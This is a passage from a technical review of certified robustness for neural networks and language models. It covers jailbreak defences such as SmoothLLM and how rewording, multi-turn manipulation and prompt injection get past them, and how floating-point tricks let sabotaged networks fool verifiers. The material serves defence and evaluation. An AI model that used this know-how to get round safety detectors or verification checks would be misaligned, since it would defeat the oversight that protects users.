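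SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) offers a guarantee about the model's responses, but only under the assumption that attacks are fragile. The defence makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some of the characters in each. It judges whether the model's response to each copy is harmful, then returns a response that agrees with the majority. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) restates the original assumption that an attacker's added text always fails once $k$ or more of its characters have changed.

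For example, an attacker might have added 100 of a prompt's 240 characters, and the defence might change 24 characters in each copy. If $k$ is 8, the attack fails in every copy where at least eight of the changes fall in the attacker's text, which happens with a probability of 86%. With ten copies, the chance that at least half of the responses are harmless is then at least 99.9%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption on the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but their success rate levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve levelled off at 1.3%, so on that curve no value of $k$ makes the assumption true.

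The researchers replace this assumption with a weaker one, that an attack still succeeds with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ once $k$ or more characters have changed. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the chance that one copy is harmless falls from 86% to 82% in the example, and the guarantee for ten copies falls from 99.9% to 99.6%. The guarantee now depends on $\varepsilon$, which the researchers estimate from two known attacks, so it covers only attacks at least as fragile as those. It does not cover an attacker who looks for text that survives the changes. One of the two attacks, which rewords the request instead of adding meaningless characters, already survived the changes more often than the other.

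Estimating $\varepsilon$ from an average success rate is also a problem because the average doesn't show how survival varies between attack texts. If every attack text survives in 5% of the altered copies, a vote among ten copies is very reliable. But the average is also 5% if one text in 20 always survives and the others never do. The vote then always fails against the texts that survive, so the defence works against only about 95% of attack texts, however many copies it uses. The formula's 99.6% is valid only if the 5% limit holds for each text separately.

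Chen and colleagues' knapsack method does not assume that attacks are fragile, and it can certify a detector that uses the same kind of noise as SmoothLLM. For a Llama-3-8B detector, the average certified radius was 3.16 changed characters anywhere in the prompt. SmoothLLM's strong figures therefore come mostly from its assumption that attacks are fragile.

### Rewording, conversations and images

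People who misuse deployed models can change more than two tokens. The harmful requests in these experiments average about 16 tokens, and someone who rewords a request may change all of them. Inserting one word at the beginning also moves every later word by one position, so under a certificate for replacements it counts as a change at almost every position. Chen and colleagues state that their certificates do not cover insertions, deletions or attacks with very long prompts. Erase-and-check covers insertions up to its limit, but it cannot recover a request that the attacker has reworded.

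Long conversations create a different problem. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite work in which manipulation over several turns raised the success rate of attacks by up to 32 percentage points. If someone spreads a harmful request over ten messages, each message may be harmless on its own. A detector that reads them one at a time may then flag none of them, which leaves no harmful verdict for a certificate to protect. Reading the whole conversation would help, but the certificate would still cover only a few changes to a much longer text.

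Images and text can also be harmless separately and harmful together. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that separate certificates for the image and the text cannot simply be combined. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the noisy copies of a captioned picture, and the worst permitted change to either the caption or the picture lowers this to 60%. A majority vote would still flag the pair after either change, but might not after both. Their method adds noise to both inputs and calculates one bound for the pair. The bound covers a limited number of token changes together with a limited Euclidean change to the image, so it still does not cover rewording.

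Another approach measures changes in the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) applies interval bounds to a detector that reads one token at a time. The intervals stay narrow if each step shrinks the uncertainty left by earlier ones. Training for this property raised the share of certified examples from 41% to 59% on a set of toxic comments. But the paper's theorem applies to a simple linear classifier and does not cover its jailbreak detector, which has a different design. It is also unclear which changes of wording correspond to a small shift in the vectors.

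### Whole responses and the actions of agents

A certificate for the response itself would be more useful than one for a detector. Chen and colleagues describe how to build one by adding noise to the prompt, having a judge rate each response, and bounding the share of safe responses. However, masking can guarantee only a low share, at most 6.25% with $\beta = 0.25$ and two changed tokens. That can be enough for a detector, which can raise an alarm over a few suspicious copies, but a system that answers users needs nearly all of its responses to be safe.

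Agents are more exposed to attack because they also read web pages, emails and files that other people wrote. An attacker can plant text in these that the model mistakes for an instruction, which is called prompt injection. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, existing defences reduce this risk but do not remove it.

Some agent actions are easier to certify than free text because they consist of a few definite values. Paying an invoice, for example, requires a payee, an amount and an account number. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) certifies such actions against an attacker who controls at most $k$ of the sources that supply the values. The model reads each source separately, and a fixed procedure then compares the results.

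If at most $k$ of $N$ independent sources are corrupted, at least $N - k$ report the true value and at most $k$ report a false one. When $N$ is greater than $2k$, only the true value can be reported by $N - k$ sources. Three sources are therefore enough to find the true value when one is corrupted. With two, the agent can safely act if they agree, but has to ask a person if they disagree.

Pandey and colleagues prove that when their procedure has to refuse, any other procedure with the same safety guarantee would have to refuse on the same evidence. The bound is tight in this sense, but the simpler version they recommend, which checks each value separately, may refuse more often. Planted text fooled four of the five current models they tested. An agent without the certificate then carried out the fraudulent action in most attacks, whereas the agent with the certificate carried out no unsafe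 action.

The main limitation is a shortage of independent sources. Two lists that copy a third count as one source, because an attacker who corrupts the third corrupts both. Pandey and colleagues examined official sanctions against 70,966 people and organisations, and found three or more separate authorities behind only about 15% of them. Roughly three quarters depended on a single authority. Among 450 software packages, none had three independent records of where its code came from. There are probably even fewer independent sources than these counts suggest, because the researchers could not trace every connection between sources.

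The proof also assumes that attackers cannot forge a source's identity and that the model reads uncorrupted sources correctly. The same model reads every source, so one systematic reading error could corrupt every value. An account number often has only one source. Voting cannot help then, and the certificate relies on the bank's record of the account holder's name and a list of approved accounts, assuming that the attacker can change neither.

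## Certificates that hold on paper and fail in the deployed system

The payment certificate at the end of the previous section depends on the bank's records being right, which no proof about the agent can establish. Other certificates rest on similar outside assumptions, and a loose bound gives no protection when one of them fails, because its extra margin covers only larger changes of the kind already certified. The invented digit classifier, for example, had a certified radius of 0.4 and a true radius of 1.0, so its label also stays the same under disturbances somewhat larger than the certified ones. That margin doesn't help if the verifier has a bug, the label was wrong from the start, or someone rotates the picture.

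### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network's weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) gives $2^{24}$, so $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0, while the 64-bit format gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ is 1 in both formats.

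Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to contradict a complete verifier. They tested classifiers of digits and small photographs with five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a standard software library. They dimmed a picture until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then found the permitted disturbance that left the smallest margin before the label changed, which was close to zero. They then added random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels until rounding errors flipped the label. For each of the five implementations, they constructed pictures whose label changed in the running program although the verifier had ruled this out.

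Slack can protect against errors this small. A rounding error of one millionth is harmless if the true smallest margin is 0.8, but a verdict of "proved" doesn't show whether that margin is 0.8 or 0.0000001, and an attacker will look for inputs where it is tiny. A complete verifier is more vulnerable to this attack than a loose one because it certifies pictures right up to the boundary.

A proved margin is safer to rely on than slack because its size is known. If a verifier proves that the margin is at least 0.5, and someone also proves that rounding changes it by at most 0.001, the certificate holds for the running program. Jia and Rinard recommend building the details of the arithmetic into both the verifier and the deployed network, or using networks that avoid floating-point arithmetic by coarsely rounding their weights and values.

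### Theoretical and practical soundness

Some verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that their bounds contain the exact real-number result despite the verifier's own rounding errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this theoretical soundness and contrasts it with practical soundness, which requires the bounds to contain every output the deployed program can produce. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the rounding, so the same network and input can have several possible outputs.

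One of their examples is a sum of 512 ones, plus $2^{53}$, minus $2^{53}$, in 64-bit floating point. The exact answer is 512, and a program that adds from left to right gets it. A program that starts with $2^{53}$ loses every 1 to rounding and ends with 0. A verifier that calculates intervals from left to right gets 512 as both the lower and the upper bound, which is correct for the exact sum but wrong for the second program.

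Szász and colleagues hid sums like this one inside a digit classifier, as switches that changed its answers when the arithmetic differed from the verifier's. On one graphics processor, one of the altered networks was 98.11% accurate when it processed images ten at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time, with the same weights and software library.

Every verifier the team tested caught the switch easiest to detect, but each missed at least two of the four kinds. One of the switches that every verifier missed never went off in any of the eight combinations of hardware, software and batch size the team tried, although a different order of addition would have set it off.

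The networks in this experiment were sabotaged, so it doesn't measure how often an honestly trained network behaves differently on different machines. Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain numbers like $2^{53}$, so their differences should be small and matter mainly near a boundary between labels. The risk is greater for someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. The supplier can choose weights that make the gap between the real-number network and the deployed one as large as they like, so no amount of slack in the bound protects against it.

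The problem can be solved if the deployed program always performs the same operations in the same order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds calculated in that order, with the same precision and rounding rules, are sound for that program. The certificate then applies only to one combination of hardware, software and batch size, so moving the network to another machine can invalidate it. Bounds that cover every possible order would avoid this restriction, but Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

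### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

Verifiers can also have bugs, and the false proofs these produce are hard to notice when nobody knows of a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, a tool called Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a benchmark of image transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

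Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built a test for such errors by planting counterexamples in networks. For each one, they picked a random point near the edge of the permitted region around an input, then trained the network to mislabel that point by a tiny margin and to resist attacks everywhere else in the region. They kept a planted point only if strong attacks failed to find any counterexample in its region. The attacks included AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps each. This left 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. If a verifier reports a proof for one of these 206 instances, the proof is false.

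Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs. Two, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared a software library that mishandled layers that average neighbouring values. The code treated the averaging window as always moving by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. The developers have since fixed the mistake. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs for 29 of 30 false properties on three of the networks, for reasons that remain unknown. On most of the other networks, no verifier reported a false proof.

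The 2025 competition included a version of the test with 50 instances. The α,β-CROWN team, which had proposed this benchmark, found a counterexample for every instance. NeuralSAT found counterexamples for 30 and reported proofs for 12 of the rest. CORA found none and reported 18 proofs. Since every instance had a counterexample, all 30 reported proofs should count as errors, but none did under one of the organisers' two scoring rules.

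### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another (Wu 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to rounding and had not noticed it in earlier competitions. They therefore scored the tools twice. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when they ran it again, and the other rule allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The table shows how many results they counted as incorrect in the main part of the competition. Some of these may be cases where a tool failed to supply a counterexample.

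| Tool | Strict rule | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

The 30 false proofs account for the whole difference between the columns for CORA and NeuralSAT. NNV's 19 errors are the conflicting CIFAR-100 proofs mentioned earlier. NNV came first on that benchmark without a penalty under the strict rule, but last with the tolerance. In the overall ranking, only the tools in fifth and sixth place swapped positions.

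A tolerance can also penalise a correct proof. If a property holds by a margin of less than one millionth, relaxing the limit by one millionth makes it false, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers now run every counterexample in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points but no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

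This makes the scoring repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no implementation-independent definition of validity for borderline counterexamples. Whether a network keeps the label for such an input depends on the machine running it.

Verifiers still report false results. On the 2026 version of the planted test, which had 60 instances, the organisers penalised eight of NeuralSAT's results and one from α,β-CROWN. On the image transformers that Marabou had seemed to solve in 2023, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the competition's winner managed 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its method may be better on these networks, but Marabou's false result looked the same at first.

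The organisers' long-term goal is to make every tool output a proof that a separate program, much simpler than the verifier, can check. This would catch mistakes like the one in the averaging code, but a checked proof about real numbers would still not cover rounding in the deployed program.

### A certified answer can be wrong

A certificate can protect a wrong answer even when the verifier has no bugs and the arithmetic matches. Cullen and colleagues argue that the certified radius is only a safe distance from the nearest input with a different label, though researchers often describe it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. The two descriptions agree only if the input is genuine and its label is correct.

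The picture of a 3 is 1.0 from a flat boundary. An attacker who can make larger changes than the certificate covers may move it 2.0 straight across the boundary, into a region that the classifier labels "8". The altered picture is 1.0 past the boundary, as far from it as the original was. If no other boundary is closer, the verifier may certify the "8" with the same radius of 0.4. The nearest picture with a different label is then one that the classifier correctly labels "3".

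The constant classifier of Cullen and colleagues is an extreme case. If it returns its label with probability 0.75 and the noise has $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothing formula gives the same valid radius of 0.34 for a genuine picture, an altered picture and a blank page.

Altered inputs may tend to have smaller certified radii, because attacks often stop just past the decision boundary. Cullen and colleagues point out that no theorem supports using a small radius as a test for tampering, and an attacker who expects the test can push the input further past the boundary. They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where not to search, and recommend that only people with trusted access to the model see them.

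A certificate is more useful if something else limits the attacker. Suppose a user receives a picture with a certified radius of 0.4 and knows that nobody could have changed it by more than 0.3. The original picture then lies within the certified region, so tampering cannot have changed the classifier's label, though that label may still be wrong.

Defenders of certificates can reply that certified accuracy already excludes wrong answers. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every image the same label would have a certified accuracy of 10%, even though it has a certificate for every image. The planted counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues also test whether the network keeps the correct label, not just its original prediction.

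The reply works for comparing models on labelled data, but it doesn't help someone with a single new, unlabelled input. Suppose a classifier is right and certified on 65% of test images, and wrong but certified on another 5%. About one in 14 certified answers is then wrong, and the certificates don't show which. Certified accuracy leaves out the 5%, so a user who knows only the certified accuracy can't calculate this error rate. The rate also doesn't hold against an attacker who sends only images that the classifier gets wrong but certifies.

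### Disturbances outside the threat model

Everyday changes to a scene can be far larger, measured pixel by pixel, than the disturbances in a certificate's threat model. Suppose a handwritten digit moves one pixel to the right, and 50 pixels along the edges of its strokes switch between black and white. A person would hardly notice the change, but its Euclidean size is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1, far beyond both the certified radius and the true radius of the invented classifier. The classifier may well read the shifted digit correctly, but neither the certificate nor its slack gives any assurance of this.

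A rotation, rain on the lens or a different sensor can also change most of the pixels at once. A certificate for each of these disturbances needs its own threat model, and several benchmarks in the competition show how hard one is to write.

The MetaRoom benchmark is about a camera moving inside a room. In 2025, the leading tools settled 99 or all 100 of its instances, but the movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark also only approximates camera movement. It specifies the range of values each pixel takes as the camera moves, and the verifier considers every combination of values within those ranges. Many of these combinations match no camera position, so a counterexample may be a picture the camera could never take.

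Another benchmark is meant to cover slanted digits. It uses a generative network trained to imitate slanting, and a proof covers every picture this network produces from a stated range of inputs. Several tools settled all 72 instances. But the proofs apply to real slanted digits only if the generative network imitates them well, which the verifier does not check.

A third benchmark includes a classifier that recognises when people ask a chatbot whether it is human. The designers generated reworded versions of each question, converted each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. In 2026, two tools settled all 1,080 boxes from this task and a medical one, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. A real user may still word the question in a way that falls outside its box, just as rewording defeats the token-level certificates of the previous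 section. A counterexample inside a box may also be a list of numbers that no sentence produces.

The verifiers settled almost every case on these three benchmarks, so better verification would add little. Evidence that the sets of disturbances match what happens in use is still missing, and it has to come from measurements of cameras, handwriting and users.

### Updates and repeated use

A certificate stops applying when the weights change, whether a developer fine-tunes the network or only stores its weights with fewer digits. Someone then has to verify the network again or bound the effect of the update. Suppose a verifier proved a margin of at least 0.5 for the old network, and the developer can prove that the update changes no score in the permitted region by more than 0.1. The top score may fall by 0.1 while a rival rises by 0.1, so the new margin is at least 0.3. The old network's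 true margin may have been larger than 0.5, but the calculation can't use the excess because nobody knows how large it is.

Certificates from random noise also have an error probability, usually 0.001 for each input. A system that certifies a million inputs can therefore issue about 1,000 wrong certificates on average, even if the errors are correlated. A wrong certificate claims a larger radius than the classifier's vote justifies. Some may be harmless because the true radius is larger still, but nobody can tell which. If the system draws fresh noise for every request, an attacker can also submit the same picture repeatedly until the system certifies a radius that is too large.

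This problem is easy to fix if the developer plans for it. An error probability of one in a billion per input keeps the chance of any wrong certificate among a million below 0.1%. With 100,000 unanimous votes, this stricter requirement lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.53σ. But it doesn't protect against faults that many certificates share. The mistake in the averaging code, for example, could have invalidated every certificate for a network with an averaging layer, however small the stated error probability.

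## What can be inferred from a bound that is correct but loose

If the verifier has no bugs, the deployed program matches the proof, and a certified radius of 0.4 is correct, a user can rely on the label staying the same under every covered disturbance smaller than 0.4. The user can't infer whether a disturbance of size 0.5 would change the label, because the label may first change just past 0.4, at 1.0 as in the invented digit classifier, or never.

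If a second sound verifier certifies 0.7 for the same picture, the user can rely on that figure despite the first verifier's lower one. Likewise, a proven upper limit of 21% on the failure rate after a shift in the inputs does not mean the rate is expected to reach 21%.

No single multiplying factor turns a bound into a good estimate for every network. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius. A factor measured on some networks may suit similar ones, but then the measurement, rather than the proof, supports the estimate.

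Taking the midpoint between a lower and an upper bound is no better. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives a counterexample. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Each of the products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ lies between 0 and 1, so the midpoint rule estimates each at one half. These estimates add up to 2, but the products themselves must add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0.

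### Comparing two systems

Suppose researchers test two classifiers on the same images with the same permitted disturbances. Classifier A has a certified accuracy of 40% and an attacked accuracy of 42%. Classifier B has a certified accuracy of 10% and an attacked accuracy of 65%. A's true worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 42%, but B's could be anywhere from 10% to 65%, so either classifier may be safer.

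Ranking one system above another is justified for the tested images when its certified figure is higher than the other's attacked figure. That was the case for SortNet and the student network on CIFAR-10, but not for the student and its teacher, whose ranges overlap. To extend the ranking to new images, the gap also has to be larger than chance could produce. With 500 images, chance can easily move a figure of 40% by four points in either direction.

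Using the same verifier on both classifiers does not make their certified figures comparable, because B may be harder to verify than A. A stronger attack or a tighter proof for B could show which classifier is more robust, whereas more work on A could move its figures by at most two points.

Someone who has to choose immediately may still have reason to prefer A. If the job requires a guaranteed accuracy of 35%, only A qualifies. Otherwise, choosing A gives up at most 25 points of worst-case accuracy (if B's is really 65% and A's is 40%), while choosing B gives up at most 32. These are reasons for a cautious person to choose A while the true worst-case accuracies are unknown, but they do not show that A is safer.

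### Failure to certify as evidence

The more often a verifier fails to certify safe systems, the less a failure to certify suggests that a system is unsafe. Suppose 900 of 1,000 systems are safe, and a sound verifier, which never certifies an unsafe system, fails to certify 60% of the safe ones. The uncertified group then contains 540 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, so an uncertified system has an 84% chance of being safe, only slightly below the original 90%.

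| Share of safe systems that the verifier fails to certify | Chance that an uncertified system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99% | 89.9% |
| 60% | 84% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0% | 0% |

A verifier's failure to prove a system safe is strong evidence that the system is unsafe if the verifier is tight, but weak evidence if it is loose. The last row describes a complete verifier with unlimited time.

Salman and colleagues' results for small digit classifiers show that the strength of the evidence from a failed certification can vary widely between networks, even with a single verification method. At a per-pixel limit of 0.1, a network trained for the relaxation was correct and stable on about 16% of the images that their best relaxation failed to certify. For a network trained against attacks, the share was between 44% and 74%. A failure was therefore strong evidence of a problem on the first network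 but weak evidence on the second.

Failure to certify is even weaker evidence about many deployed models. Li and colleagues note that most incomplete verifiers cannot certify high robustness for models whose defences were designed only to resist attacks. Nearly all such models fail certification, so failing barely helps to distinguish the robust ones from the rest. Running several similar verifiers doesn't help much, because they tend to fail for the same reason.

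An unsuccessful attack can provide further evidence of safety. Suppose an attack breaks 80% of unsafe systems. Among the 640 uncertified systems, it exposes 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and none of the safe ones. If it finds nothing wrong with a system, the chance that the system is safe rises to 540 out of 560, or 96%. The 80% figure is the weak point because it has to come from systems already known to be unsafe. A new system may be unsafe and still resist the attack, for example because its gradients are uninformative.

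### When slack changes a decision

Decisions usually depend on whether a system meets a threshold set by a law, a standard or the developer. The invented classifier has a certified radius of 0.4 and a true radius of 1.0, and the best attack succeeds at 1.3. Suppose the classifier may be used only if someone proves that it meets the required radius.

| Required radius | Decision with the present proof | Decision with a perfect proof |
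|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | approve | approve |
| 0.7 | reject, though the classifier is safe enough | approve |
| 1.1 | reject, without knowing whether it is safe enough | reject |
| 1.5 | reject, because an attack succeeds | reject |

Slack changes the decision only in the second row, where the requirement is 0.7 and slack is the only obstacle to approval. At 0.3, a certificate ten times as large would lead to the same approval. The developer does not know the true radius, so they cannot tell the second row from the third. They can see, however, that a tighter proof might help only if the requirement lies between 0.4 and 1.3.

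The requirement itself may contain hidden slack, because safety margins multiply when people add them separately. Suppose that disturbances in use never exceed 0.0625. The camera's manufacturer doubles this to 0.125 in the data sheet, and the engineers who install the camera double it again to 0.25. The company's safety rule requires a certified radius of twice the engineers' figure, which is 0.5. If the verifier can prove only half the true radius, a classifier needs a true radius of 1.0 to pass, which is 16 times the largest disturbance it will meet. Yet a classifier that just passes appears to have no margin, because its certified radius equals the required 0.5.

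Under these rules, a classifier with a true radius of 0.9 fails, although it can withstand 14 times what it will meet. If the company then acquires a verifier that proves the full radius, a classifier with a true radius of 0.5 passes under the same rules, with a reserve of only a factor of 8. Half of the old reserve came from the looseness of the proof, which nobody had recorded.

People who notice the excess margin can make things worse by removing it. If two teams each remove a factor of 4 because they believe the other's margin will cover them, no margin is left. A safer approach is for each team to pass on its figure and its uncertainty without a margin, and for one person to apply a single stated margin at the end.

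Publishing the attack's radius beside the certified one takes little extra work and shows whether a better proof could raise the certified radius much. But readers may mistake the attack's radius for the true one, and neither radius measures how often the system fails in ordinary use.

### Evidence from operation without failures

A record of operation without failures is evidence about ordinary use. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If an autonomous vehicle had the same rate, it would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. In classical statistics, 275 million fatality-free miles therefore give 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. This calculation does not use what engineers already knew about the vehicle.

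Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate and so needs more detail than anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and others, needs only a few facts about the prior and finds the lowest final confidence that any prior consistent with those facts would give.

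Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to autonomous vehicles. Suppose that an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that the fatality rate is at most $\varepsilon$, one hundredth of the human rate $p$. If the test passes without a fatality, the worst prior places the 90% exactly at $\varepsilon$, the highest rate allowed for a good vehicle. It places the other 10% just above $p$, where an unsafe vehicle has the best chance of getting through the test unnoticed. After $n$ fatality-free miles, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is therefore at least

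$$\frac{0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + 0.1\,(1-p)^n}.$$

This reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in $\varepsilon$, reaching 95% takes 476 million miles. The method can require more or less testing than the classical one, depending on what the assessor can justify in advance.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests using certified bounds on a network's error as the prior knowledge. But Zhao and colleagues show that if the assessor knows only how likely the failure rate is to be below $\varepsilon$, no amount of testing supports a claim lower than $\varepsilon$. If a loose bound proves only that the failure rate is at most 1%, the developer cannot use this calculation to claim 0.1%, however long the system runs without failing.

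For many decisions, the chance of getting through the next year matters more than the failure rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a lower bound on that chance. If an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, and the system then operates for a period without a mishap, the chance that it will operate without one for a further period five times as long is at least 94%. The worst case is a faulty system that had about a 70% chance of surviving the first period, because a less reliable system would probably have failed already and a much more reliable one might survive the second period too.

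The method adds little when the future period is much longer than the past one. To be 95% confident about a period 100 times as long, the assessor has to be about 95% confident at the start. Bishop and colleagues say their reasoning does not create evidence "out of thin air". They present the method as a way to expand a fleet in stages, with a known risk at each stage.

*SCSC Talk* (2022), the abstract of a talk on testing autonomous vehicles, objects that this kind of staged expansion exposes road users to undue risk, even when developers argue that the vehicle is "probably perfect". The 90% is a judgement about the vehicle's design and testing. If it is too high, other road users bear the consequences while evidence accumulates. The talk proposes basing each expansion on the whole safety argument instead of on miles driven.

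### How a cautious calculation can mislead

The conservative method shows how much a conclusion can depend on details that nobody has justified. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an example in which an assessor must become 99% confident that a piece of software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 successful tests are enough. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure probability, the conservative method requires 46,861. The uniform prior's finer details therefore reduced the number of tests required by about nine tenths.

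A single failure can outweigh a great deal of evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with one fatality, showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is no more than 4.12 per billion miles requires 3.88 billion miles under the worst-case prior, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. Under the worst-case prior, a good vehicle almost never causes a death, so one death is strong evidence that the vehicle is bad. They set the lowest possible rate at $10^{-15}$ per mile. Had they allowed a rate of zero, one death would have reduced the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of further driving could have raised it.

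Even a calculation designed to be cautious can give too optimistic a result when information is missing. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. The assessor knows a lower limit on the total failure rate but not on either kind of failure. If the log records a false alarm, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero, because a good monitor might never raise one. If the log records only that one failure occurred, the assessor knows less but can regain the required confidence after enough further successes.

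An assumption that is cautious for one question can be optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues warn against using the worst prior for a vehicle's average fatality rate to calculate confidence in a limit on that rate. In the example with 90% prior confidence, after ten million fatality-free miles, their formulas give 91% confidence with the correct worst prior and 96% with the prior for the average rate. This second prior assumes that an unsafe vehicle has a much higher fatality rate, so ten million miles without a death lower the probability that the vehicle is unsafe by too much.

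The basic calculations also assume that failures are independent and that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Salako and Muhammad cite work in which small departures from independence had a large effect. Now suppose the developer updates a vehicle after it has completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more fatality-free miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version did.

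### Heuristic estimates instead of proofs

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed giving up the guarantee to get a more useful number. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and the question stays open until a valid proof is found. Their heuristic estimator would always return a best guess and revise it as new arguments arrived. Its basic rule is to treat two quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think they are related.

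This rule suits the parts of a network that look like noise. The compact proofs for small transformers had to allow for the worst combination of errors, whereas an estimator would assume that most of the errors cancel.

It could also help with failures too rare to find by testing. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an illustrative catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Confirming that by running the system on random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ runs, whereas estimating the three chances separately would take about three million.

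The most serious objection is that such an estimate can understate the risk. If one unusual kind of input triggers all three conditions, the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this kind of mistake with a small logic circuit. Treating every gate as independent gives a 47% chance that the output is 1, but the true figure is 25% because two of the gates share an input. The estimate is too high for an output of 1 and too low for an output of 0, so it understates the risk only if an output of 0 counts as a failure.

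More arguments do not always improve an estimate. Suppose a total is the sum of three numbers, each 1 or −1, and the initial estimate is 0. A proof that the first number is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are −1, the total is −1, and a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. A developer who wants approval could therefore point out only the relationships that favour it. Selecting proofs in this way is less dangerous for a bound, because another correct proof can tighten the bound but never make it false.

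ARC replies that proofs may never be strong enough for large networks, so refusing to estimate leaves only testing, which misses rare failures. Its researchers aim to make estimates at least as accurate as random testing with the same amount of computation. The claim that this is always possible, which they call the matching sampling principle, is still a conjecture. If true, it would mean that a short enough explanation of each network exists, but not that anyone can find it, so ARC also studies a version in which finding the explanation takes about as much computation as training the network.

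*Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internal structure estimate the probability of rare outputs better than simple random sampling, and that the team then moved to simpler, randomly initialised networks. ARC has since found methods that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continues the work on what a consistent estimator would look like. A critic commenting on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* asks for a less ambitious programme that does more to test the assumptions behind such estimates. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance that finding explanations is practical below 50%, and the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

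Suppose a developer will accept at most one catastrophe in a billion runs. A catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, and the developer has proved that each holds at most once in a million runs. The proof limits the chance of a catastrophe to one in a million, which is too weak for approval. Treating the conditions as independent gives an estimate of $10^{-18}$, far below the developer's limit. But if there is a 0.1% chance that the conditions always occur together, the chance of a catastrophe can rise to about one in a billion. To rely on the estimate, the developer has to be more than 99.9% sure that the conditions are not linked in this way.

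## Relying on certificates in regulation, standards and company decisions

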